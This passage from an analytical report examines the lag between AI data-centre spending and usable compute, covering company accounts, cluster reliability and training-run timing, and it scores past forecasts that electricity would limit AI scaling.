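- on chips: $67 billion × 1.7^0.5 ≈ $87 billion
- on buildings: $33 billion × 1.7^2 ≈ $96 billion

The total is $183 billion, or 1.8 times the cost of the capacity now opening. A single lag of about 14 months would give the same ratio. Buildings make up a third of the cost of a finished site but just over half of current spending, because the company is paying for the much larger sites it will open in two years.

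### Traces of the lag in accounts

Several entries in a company's accounts show how far its money has got.

| Entry | What it records | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | rent the company has agreed to pay for buildings it can't use yet | construction, power, chips |
| Purchase commitments | orders the company is bound to pay for | manufacture or construction |
| Construction in progress | money spent on assets not yet in service | completion and testing |
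| Long-lived assets | land and buildings | chips, and sometimes construction |
| Short-lived assets | servers and chips | installation, if they aren't already running |

Companies that rent out computing power may also report contracted power, which they have secured, and active power, which is ready for customers.

### Microsoft

In the quarter to September 2025, half of Microsoft's capex went on short-lived assets such as chips. A year later the share was about 75%, according to Cailian Press. In October 2025 Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said the company had for several years been short of space and power for its chips, not chips, as CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reported. The later shift toward chips is consistent with Microsoft filling newly opened buildings.

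But an accounting change may also have raised the short-lived share. In July 2026 Microsoft began spreading the cost of its data centers over 25 years instead of 15. Under accounting rules, more of its future data center leases will therefore count as operating leases, which capex leaves out. For this reason alone, Microsoft (2026) lowered its capex forecast for the calendar year by about 8%, from $190 billion to about $175 billion. It said its investment plans hadn't otherwise changed.

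Cash payments are a poor guide to when equipment arrives. Microsoft paid $115.9 billion for property and equipment in the year to June 2026, 1.8 times as much as the year before (Microsoft, 2026). At the end of that June, it had $26.7 billion of purchases it hadn't yet paid for, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. Adding that increase to the cash payments gives purchases of about $136 billion for the year, double the $67 billion that the same calculation gives for the previous year. Some of the unpaid equipment may already have been running, which would make its lag from payment to computing power negative.

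Other money leaves Microsoft well before a server exists. In June 2026 the company was owed $27.8 billion in connection with buying server components, up from $8.2 billion a year earlier. It probably buys these components for the manufacturers who assemble its servers. It had also set aside $11.3 billion in restricted investments under an agreement with a supplier, and neither sum is part of capex.

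Microsoft's annual report doesn't list construction in progress separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the company's $183 billion of buildings is unfinished. It does disclose $34.6 billion of commitments for construction, mainly of data centers.

Microsoft's leases reach much further ahead. At the end of June 2026 it had $329.1 billion of leases that hadn't begun, according to BTW Media, up from $92.7 billion in Microsoft's accounts a year earlier. They start between fiscal 2027 and 2033 and run for up to 20 years, so the total doesn't belong in a single year's capex. BTW Media also reports that some leases depend on conditions that may not be met, and that not all are for data centers. Still, a 3.6-fold increase in one year is strong evidence that Microsoft has committed to far more capacity than it can use soon.

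Meanwhile, the last part of the lag has shortened. Microsoft says that in its largest regions it cut the time from a GPU's arrival to its first use by nearly 50% over the year to June 2026. It hasn't said how many days that saves.

A single quarter's capex is weak evidence about the lag. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion for the quarter to September 2026 but spent $45.2 billion, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. A late delivery or a lease that began a few weeks later than planned could explain part of such a gap. Microsoft again expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai.

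### CoreWeave

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, reports both contracted and active power. Its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) put active power at about 590 MW and contracted power at 2.9 GW. By June 2026 it had 1.5 GW active and about 3.7 GW contracted, according to The Energy Mag. It expects to have 1.85 GW active at the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026).

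These figures give a rough lag from contract to operation. CoreWeave had contracted 2.9 GW by September 2025, but its active power will still be less than two thirds of that at the end of 2026, 15 months later. At its average pace over those 15 months, it would reach 2.9 GW around the start of 2028, a lag of about 27 months. At the faster pace of the second quarter of 2026, when it added nearly 500 MW, the lag would be about 21 months. Both estimates assume that contracted power includes power already active. The real wait is probably longer, because CoreWeave signed many of those contracts well before September 2025.

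CoreWeave's accounts for the third quarter of 2025 show how a late building can delay spending. Capex was $1.9 billion, less than expected, while construction in progress rose by $2.8 billion to $6.9 billion, according to Alpha Spread. Unfinished assets grew by more than the quarter's capex, so the two figures don't count the same equipment at the same time. CoreWeave then cut its 2025 capex forecast to $12–14 billion because of delays, as Converge Digest reported. One of the projects it was waiting for was Core Scientific's late site in Denton. CoreWeave's backlog of customer contracts almost doubled that quarter, so capex alone would have been a misleading measure of demand. The company now plans to spend $37–39 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 forecast.

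A smaller company also has to find the money to cover the lag. CoreWeave had a backlog of $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026, about nine years of revenue at that quarter's rate. It has to pay for the chips up front but collects most of this money only once they are running. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) puts the company's interest bill for the quarter at $846 million. Customers paid $2.1 billion in advance, more than CoreWeave's operating cash flow.

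### Price rises and spending on other things

Capex can rise without buying any more computing power. In April 2026 Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion forecast to higher prices for memory and other components, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The forecast was 61% above the previous year's spending, but would have been only about 40% above it without the price rises. A forecaster who applied a lag to the 61% figure would overestimate future compute, even if the lag were correct.

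Better chips have the opposite effect, because each dollar may buy more computing power than it did a year earlier. To correct for both effects, a forecaster needs to know which chips a company bought and at what price, but company accounts rarely include either.

The accounts also don't separate AI from the rest of the business. Microsoft's short-lived assets include ordinary processors as well as GPUs, and Hood said customers were using both AI and non-AI infrastructure. CoreWeave's spending is easier to interpret because nearly all of its business is AI, but its accounts don't show whether customers use the chips to train models or to run them.

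### Anthropic's $50 billion plan

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, with sites coming online during 2026. Its annualized revenue was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan. That debt funds the buildings and chips separately, so the timing of each can be measured.

Five project companies borrowed the money for the buildings before construction started.

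| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
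| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

The cloud company Fluidstack leases the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. It starts paying rent as each developer hands over capacity, so the first rent payment marks the end of construction but not the start of computing. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

A separate company is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy the TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. The chip company Broadcom backs $30 billion of this debt. Most of the backed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the other $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Part of the difference is because the lenders with Broadcom's backing are also repaid first.

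The racks had begun to arrive by August 2026, nine months after the announcement, which is consistent with the promise that sites would start opening that year. Most of the money comes later, in roughly 16 payments. The lenders expected to have paid about $24 billion, or 70% of the total, by summer 2027. If they pay at an even rate from August 2026, they will have paid half the total by about April 2027, 17 months after the announcement. Technicians still have to install the racks after the payments. Epoch AI's account gives no opening dates for individual sites, so the payments are a better guide to progress than the buildings.

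Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing power. Anthropic's timeline supports this, since lenders committed much of the money in early 2026, months before most of the racks were due. But the lenders had help from Broadcom and Google, and a developer without such partners might have to wait for financing as well as hardware.

Very little of this spending would appear as capex in Anthropic's accounts, because other companies own the racks and the buildings. Adding up every company's accounts, however, can count the same building more than once, since it could appear as construction in progress at the developer, as a future lease at Fluidstack and as a commitment at Anthropic.

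### Stargate against its schedule

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced that Stargate would invest $500 billion over four years. Fifteen months later only about 0.3 GW was running, all of it at Abilene. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, that is about $9 billion of working data centers, or less than 2% of the planned investment. If Abilene reached 1 GW in November 2026, the figure rose to about $30 billion, or 6%, with nearly half of the four years gone. These figures leave out money already spent on unfinished sites, and large programs start slowly, so Stargate could still meet its target.

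Individual sites are delayed by much less than that gap might suggest. Abilene is about four months behind Epoch AI's November 2025 projection, New Mexico is probably about half a year late, and the first Shackelford County building, promised for late 2026, may open in 2027. Most of Stargate's planned capacity isn't running because it wasn't due yet. Counting the $500 billion as computing power on the day it was announced would have produced a far larger error than taking each site's opening date at face value.

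### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW data center over a 12-year life, including its resale value at the end. In the model, a data center in the United States is worth about $10 billion to its owner. They then recalculated the value with a delayed opening.

| Delay | Value lost | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $59 million |
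| 6 months | $353 million | $59 million |
| 12 months | $543 million | $45 million |
| 18 months | $877 million | $49 million |

A one-year delay costs about 5.5% of the site's value, more than the $441 million lost if electricity prices doubled. The losses rise unevenly, with the second six months of delay adding $190 million and the third adding $334 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the model's trends more than any specific figure.

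The site would earn nearly $200 million a month at first, so a one-year delay holds back about $2.4 billion of revenue. The owner loses less than a quarter of that because most of the revenue still comes in later. The owner also doesn't have to buy the chips until the building is nearly ready.

For a gigawatt site, a proportionate loss would be about $5.4 billion a year. Doubling the price of an on-site power plant would add $5 billion, so on these figures it would barely be worth paying that to start a year earlier. Holbrook and colleagues thought it would pay for itself many times over. They assumed that each gigawatt could bring in $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models, while the Carnegie model uses a figure of about $24 billion from renting out chips. An AI developer with popular models may well earn closer to the higher figure.

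The result is also very sensitive to the price of computing time. A 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to the site's value, so a year's delay lowers that value about as much as a 3% fall in revenue. Misjudging that price could easily cost an owner more than opening a year late.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think delays could become more expensive. If companies sign longer chip contracts or make their own chips, delivery dates may be fixed years ahead, and chips would sit in warehouses whenever a building was late. Microsoft still has some protection against this. Hood told investors in July 2026 that the company can wait to order chips, its largest expense, because they take less time to arrive than buildings take to build.

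## From powered hardware to training runs

A large training run can't start on the first day a building has power, cooling and racks of chips. Engineers first have to find the faulty parts, tune the network and get the training software working. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware began earning revenue about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut this lag to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

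### Testing a new cluster

In most large training runs, thousands of chips each process a share of a batch of data, then exchange results before any of them starts the next batch. One failed chip or cable can therefore stop the whole job, and one slow chip delays all the others.

Operators begin with burn-in tests, which run every machine hard so that weak parts fail before training starts. They also check the software versions and the network links. At Colossus 1, engineers ran into mismatched firmware, cable faults and occasional errors caused by cosmic rays, according to R&D World. Parts that slow down are harder to find than parts that fail. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on networking software, describes parts that run below full speed for thousands of training steps.

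A new type of chip makes all of this harder. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 such accelerators, which the team began using in spring 2025. Many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computation had begun, so some machines were probably faulty from the start. The team began testing each machine before giving it work and automated much of the repair process. The time to return a faulty machine to service fell from 116 hours to 12. Within months, the share of the cluster in effective use rose almost eightfold, to 94%.

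The software for the new chips also had bugs. One made the chips calculate the model's updates wrongly and took the team four days to find. The team's own choice of starting values for the model caused a worse failure, which took 14 days to diagnose and wasted 15 days of training. On unfamiliar hardware, engineers can't easily tell software bugs from problems caused by their own choices.

Liquid-cooled racks can also leak, but there is little public data on how often this delays a cluster. Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions that Meta recorded on a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs. This is weak evidence about newer racks, because those GPUs used an older generation of memory and operators cool many chips of that age with air.

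Testing can also increase a cluster's output. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Meta had planned to run each GPU at 960 watts instead of the maximum 1,200 so that the same power supply could support more GPUs. Once the GPUs were running, engineers found that the racks' sensors overstated power use. The engineers then raised the limit to 1,020 watts and gained 2–3% in performance.

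### Failures during training

Even a well-tested cluster keeps failing. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and hardware caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) covers Meta's larger clusters.

| Cluster | Chips | Date | Time between failures | Time spent training |
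|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research, new chip type | over 1,440 | 2025 | 2.7 hours (median) | not stated |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 2024 | 3 hours | over 90% |
| Meta, later run | about 32,000 | published 2026 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, largest scale | about 100,000 | published 2026 | 18 minutes | 44% |

The 2.6-hour figure comes from Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, assuming eight GPUs per server. On the same assumption, the Llama 3 cluster had a rate of about 3.8, so Meta's hardware or methods had improved. Failures among Microsoft's new accelerators were about as frequent as among Llama 3's GPUs, even though Microsoft had less than a tenth as many chips running.

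At 100,000 GPUs, even very reliable parts fail often. *MCCL* gives the example of 100,000 network links that each last five years on average, where one would fail about every 26 minutes. Meta's 18 minutes between failures is worse than its smaller cluster would suggest, since that cluster's failure rate per server would give about 50 minutes.

After a failure, the operator replaces the faulty machine and restarts the job from its last saved state, called a checkpoint. All the GPUs then have to reconnect, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. At the larger scale, the whole restart took up to 10 minutes, which could leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training.

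Salpekar and colleagues got around this by dividing the GPUs into groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%, a gain equivalent to adding 80% more GPUs under the old method. They tested the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

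### Why power use swings

When the chips pause to exchange results, their power use falls together, and it jumps again when the next batch starts. An H100's draw can fall by 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). If 50,000 H100s drawing 700 watts each fell by that much together, the swing would be 28 MW. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) puts the largest swings at hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

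Power plants can't follow such rapid changes. Fossil-fuel generators typically adjust their output by 5 to 50 MW a minute, as Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) explain in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*. The generators' heavy spinning parts absorb small imbalances, but large imbalances can disturb the grid's voltage and frequency. *EasyRider* reports that some new data centers have been refused because of this risk, so power swings can cause delays both before and after a site opens.

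One remedy for power swings is to run meaningless calculations on idle GPUs. Meta's program can make each GB200 draw nearly 800 watts, and it reduces this load when the real job needs the chip. Ardestani and colleagues found that it removed the swings caused by training and slowed the job by less than 3%. On a cluster of 83,000 GPUs, that slowdown could still lose the work of up to about 2,500 of them. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year at a gigawatt site, which is small compared with the price of the hardware.

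Batteries like those at Colossus 1 avoid most of this waste by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they start again. *EasyRider* proposes building a similar buffer into each rack, which would turn a sudden 80% drop in power demand into a gradual change on the grid over tens of seconds.

### Getting more training from existing chips

An AI developer waiting for a new site can move chips from serving users to training. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on computing power for serving users, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it spent roughly $5 billion on computing power for research and training. Moving all of the spending on serving users to research and training would have left OpenAI with no product to sell, and would have increased research and training spending by only 36%. OpenAI's total computing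 power was growing about fourfold a year, a rate that produces a 36% increase in less than three months.

Developers have more room to enlarge final training runs by using compute from the rest of research and development. Final runs used a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the three companies Epoch AI examined. But developers also need compute for experiments to learn how to train the next model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI made GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5 partly because a larger run would have needed more experiments than it had the time or chips for. The chips may also be spread across too many sites. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies lacked enough computing power in one location for a much larger run.

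A developer can also train for longer on the same chips. According to Epoch AI, training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The drawback is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold, for a combined gain of about 4.05-fold.

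If a developer has a fixed release date and a run uses the chips and methods available when it starts, a run of *L* years has an effective size proportional to *L* × 4.05^(−*L*). This is largest when *L* = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.715 years, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate of 8.6 months.

| Length of run | Effective size, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
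| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Training runs are not worth extending beyond about nine months, though the penalty for doing so is small at first. Epoch AI's 90% range for the best length is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Developers can probably add new chips during a run, which would reduce the penalty for a long one.

On current trends, training runs would reach the limit on their length around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range extends from August 2025 to September 2029. The compute used in the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Without the 1.4-fold contribution from longer runs, growth would slow to about 2.9- to 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

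Renting gets a developer capacity quickly, but only by taking it from another user. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, which was already running, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) puts the agreement at about 325,000 GPUs. If that count covers the whole deal, Anthropic is paying up to $46,000 per GPU per year. For comparison, buying an H100 cost an estimated $30,000–40,000 in 2024, according to The Stack. However, the rent also covers power and the building, and some of the chips are newer than the H100. Epoch AI reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

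Training across separate buildings lets a developer combine smaller blocks of power. Salpekar and colleagues say a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings. Messages between GPUs in different buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building, where its GPUs communicate constantly, and sends only the combined updates between buildings.

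Distant or mismatched sites are harder to combine. SpaceX planned to train its most advanced models across three campuses but ran into communication delays and hardware differences, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Techyes' *SpaceX reportedly rented out Colossus 1 AI data center* (2026). It then rented out capacity instead. Google seems to be the furthest ahead in training across sites, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues have called it the "master of multi-datacenter-training".

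### The leading developers' share of world compute

Most of the world's AI chips belong to someone other than the leading model developers, which gives those developers room to grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI 600,000–700,000. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total, of which 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The three companies therefore used around 20–30% of the compute in operation, though Epoch AI calls its estimates for individual developers tentative.

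A developer's compute grows by a factor equal to the growth in world supply multiplied by the growth in the developer's share of it. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's roughly tripled, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third. If a group of developers started with 20% of the world's compute and its share grew at that rate every year, it would hold 36% after two years, 63% after four and 84% after five. After that, the group's compute could grow only slightly faster than the world total.

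The three companies could run out of room to increase their combined share sooner if Google and Meta also devote more of their chips to advanced models. Deals among the three don't create more room. For example, renting Colossus 1 from xAI lets Anthropic train larger models but doesn't change the combined share.

### From Colossus 1 to Grok 3

The xAI model Grok 3 offers one of the best-documented cases of the lag between a new cluster and a finished model.

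| Date | Event | Days since first training |
|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2024 | Musk says the cluster has begun training | 0 |
| September 2, 2024 | Musk announces that 100,000 GPUs are online | 42 |
| Late September 2024 | all 100,000 run at the same time | about 65 |
| Early January 2025 | xAI finishes pretraining, the main stage of training | about 165 |
| February 17, 2025 | xAI releases Grok 3 | 210 |

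Musk said training began only 19 days after the hardware arrived. But SemiAnalysis estimated that xAI had only about 32,000 GPUs at the time, according to Datatechvibe's *xAI’s Memphis Supercluster is Live, with up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*. Semafor reported the September milestone, citing people with knowledge of the project. The pretraining date comes from Junge's *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*.

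The whole lag, from the first job in July to Grok 3's release, was about seven months, or five and a half from Musk's September announcement. It isn't clear that the first job was part of Grok 3's training, so the run itself may have been shorter. Construction before that job had taken about three months, so releasing the model took more than twice as long as building the first part of the cluster. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* that Musk had hoped to release Grok 3 by December. He missed that target by at least seven weeks.

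xAI used its new capacity for a much larger run. Musk said Grok 3's pretraining took ten times as much compute as Grok 2's, according to Shilov, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Grok 2 had used about 15,000 H100s, so 100,000 would account for a factor of less than seven. xAI probably also trained for longer or used the chips more efficiently.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about as long. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI says it trained the model at Abilene, where the first buildings began operating in September 2025. It released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, seven months later and almost two years after crews began clearing the land. OpenAI doesn't specify which stages of training took place there, so this case is less certain than Grok 3's.

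Colossus 2 shows that the lag can be much longer. Its first cluster began running in October 2025, and xAI planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In early December 2026 the model still wasn't out, according to 凤凰网. Musk said the team had spent six to eight months rewriting its training software, and the site was also supplying Anthropic. The company released other models in the meantime, including Grok 4.6 in August, so the delay doesn't mean the chips were idle.

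## Forecasts that electricity would become the binding limit, and what happened

In early 2024, AI companies were still struggling to buy enough chips, but several people predicted that electricity would soon be harder to get. Some gave dates and quantities that can now be checked.

### The predictions

In early 2024, at a conference run by the German company Bosch, Elon Musk predicted that electricity would run short the following year. New Atlas' *Elon Musk* quotes his remarks that chips had been the shortage a year earlier, that electrical transformers would be next, and that in 2025 companies "just can't find enough electricity to run all the chips". He also thought that the computing power coming online was growing tenfold every six months, or a hundredfold a year, but sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year.

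Mark Zuckerberg made a milder version of the argument in an interview that April, saying that energy would constrain new clusters before cost did.

According to Pandey and colleagues, SemiAnalysis forecast in March 2024 that AI data centers in the United States would need more than 28 GW by 2026, up from about 3 GW in 2023. The firm expected this demand to overwhelm American supply chains.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 GW around 2026 and 10 GW around 2028, and power to be the main constraint on supply.

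In January 2025, RAND estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 GW of power by 2027. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which uses data from early 2025, called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity and described access to advanced chips as "a secondary concern".

Musk repeated his forecast at Davos in January 2026 with a later date, saying that chip production would exceed what companies could turn on "very soon", perhaps that year (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips*). But that same month, cloud companies were telling TSMC that chips were their bottleneck.

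### How Epoch AI calculated the limits to 2030

The most detailed forecast is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024. Epoch AI asked whether the compute used to train leading models could keep growing about fourfold a year. The largest training runs at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), so six more years of growth at that rate would lead to runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

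Epoch AI considered four possible limits: power, chips, training data and latency (the delay in passing results between chips). For power and chips, it estimated the supply in 2030 and the share that one developer could devote to a single run. It then calculated how much training that share could support in two to nine months. It used ranges for most of the inputs and combined them in a simulation.

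To find out how much power a 2030 run would need, Epoch AI scaled up a known one. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s, each needing about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 MW. The 2030 run would need about 5,000 times as much compute. However, Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

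27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

US data centers of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity. At 15% growth a year, they would have about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of it into one training run, the run could draw about 8 GW, only a little more than it would need.

This result is very sensitive to the growth rate, because AI gets the capacity left over from other uses. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, about 11 GW would be left for AI. At 20%, it would be about 59 GW.

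| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Tokens are the small pieces of text, or their equivalent in images and video, that a model trains on. The range for data is the widest because nobody knows how much images and video can add to text. Epoch AI left out AI-generated data, which could raise the limit a lot.

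Latency limits training because a model has to finish one batch of data before starting the next. Each batch takes some minimum time, however many chips the developer has, and that time grows with the size of the model. A nine-month run can therefore process only a limited number of batches.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power likely to be the first constraint and chips the second. But it thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and the United States had added about 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. It estimated that power for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs by 2030, which a determined buyer could afford.

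Epoch AI assumed the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting. Its power ceiling therefore reflects what suppliers in 2024 expected to build, not what buyers could get by paying more.

### What has changed since the study

Data centers have obtained power faster than the study assumed. It used a range of 10–30% for annual growth in US capacity, but the country probably added 13–18 GW in 2026, or 29–40% of the roughly 45 GW it had at the start of the year.

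AI's share has also grown quickly. AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* assumes that half is American, while Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. These shares imply 15–22 GW of American AI capacity at the end of 2025. If most new data centers in 2026 were for AI, American AI capacity is now about 25–40 GW, so the 30 GW that the study expected in 2030 may have arrived about four years early.

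Epoch AI raised its forecast in August 2025 in *Scaling Intelligence*, a paper with the Electric Power Research Institute. The paper projected that American AI capacity would exceed 50 GW by 2030 and that the largest training runs would need more than 4 GW. It estimated American AI capacity at the time to be 5 GW, which was probably much too low because it is hard to reconcile with 30 GW worldwide a few months later.

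The study also underestimated how much wafer supply would limit AI. Epoch AI expected data center GPUs to use about 20% of the most advanced wafers through 2030 and didn't think wafers would be the main limit. By 2026, AI was using more than half of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, and wafer supply had become one of the main limits.

By December 2025, Epoch AI was much less worried about power. Its *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power shortages will add months to construction, not years. However, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

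### Scoring four separate claims

Arguments about the "power bottleneck" often mix up four claims, and the evidence for them differs.

| Claim | What happened in 2025 | What happened in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's demand for power would rise fast | AI data centers reached about 30 GW worldwide | American AI capacity reached about 25–40 GW | Right |
| Power would delay some sites | Microsoft lacked powered buildings, and halls stood empty in Santa Clara | Tents at Meta's Prometheus site stood finished without power | Right |
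| Power would bind before chips | True for Microsoft, but packaging and memory were short across the industry | Wafers and memory were short, and few large buyers could get all they wanted | Partly right in 2025, mostly wrong in 2026 |
| Power would stop frontier training from growing | The largest site grew from 100,000 to 471,000 H100-equivalents | It grew to 1,475,000 | Wrong so far |

SemiAnalysis called its 28 GW forecast "very accurate" in December 2025, before the year it covered had begun. The estimate of 25–40 GW suggests that the forecast was about right. But the forecast was of demand, and its accuracy doesn't show that supply chains were overwhelmed, because if data centers did draw that much power, the supply must have been available.

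Few of the forecasters claimed that power would stop training from growing. Musk's prediction for 2025 came closest. Epoch AI's study concluded that power would not stop it, although people often cite the study as a warning about power.

### Buildings without power

The best-known evidence that power became the binding limit is a remark by Microsoft's Satya Nadella about chips he couldn't plug in. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he was asked on a podcast with OpenAI's Sam Altman in late 2025 whether there might be too much computing power within two or three years. He said the biggest issue was power, and that a company unable to build fast enough near a power supply might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory".

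That part of his answer was hypothetical, but he then said "that is my problem today", according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*. He added that chip supply wasn't the issue. This is strong evidence, since he was describing his own company's problem and had little to gain by admitting it. However, he didn't say how many chips were idle or for how long. The "warm shells" he lacked are buildings as well as power supplies, so slow construction may have been part of the problem.

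CSIS claims more broadly that the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity for the chips they already own. Nadella's remark supports this for Microsoft but not for Google. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Google had trouble getting enough of its own TPUs.

The other well-known case is in Santa Clara, California. Gittelsohn and Ma (2025), in *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power*, describe two vacant data centers, each designed for 48 MW. Digital Realty applied to build one in 2019, and Stack Infrastructure sought planning approval for the other in 2021. The city's utility was carrying out a $450 million upgrade to serve them and other customers, and expected to finish in 2028.

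These buildings show that a developer can finish construction and still wait years for electricity. They are weaker evidence about AI training, because together they would use 96 MW, about a tenth of the IT power at Colossus 2, and they were meant for cloud customers who need to be near a city, whereas an AI developer can train a model elsewhere, such as in Texas.

The buildings did have some power. Stack was advertising 12 MW for immediate lease, and Digital Realty hoped to get the rest of its power by the end of 2025. The buildings also contained no expensive chips. Digital Realty typically spends 20–25% of a project's construction cost on the shell before fitting it out. At its average American construction cost of $13.3 million per megawatt, the shell of a 48 MW site would cost about $130–160 million, though building in Silicon Valley costs more.

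The wait was longer than usual but not unique. A Digital Realty spokesman told Gittelsohn and Ma that a wait of about three years was typical for most of the United States. Dominion, the utility serving northern Virginia, had said that some large data centers could wait seven years.

### Growth despite the shortage

The strongest evidence against a hard limit is that the largest sites kept growing. The record for computing power at one site rose almost 15-fold between September 2024 and November 2026. The 1 GW cluster that Aschenbrenner forecast also arrived about when he expected, since Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power by June 2026. Across the industry, AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI.

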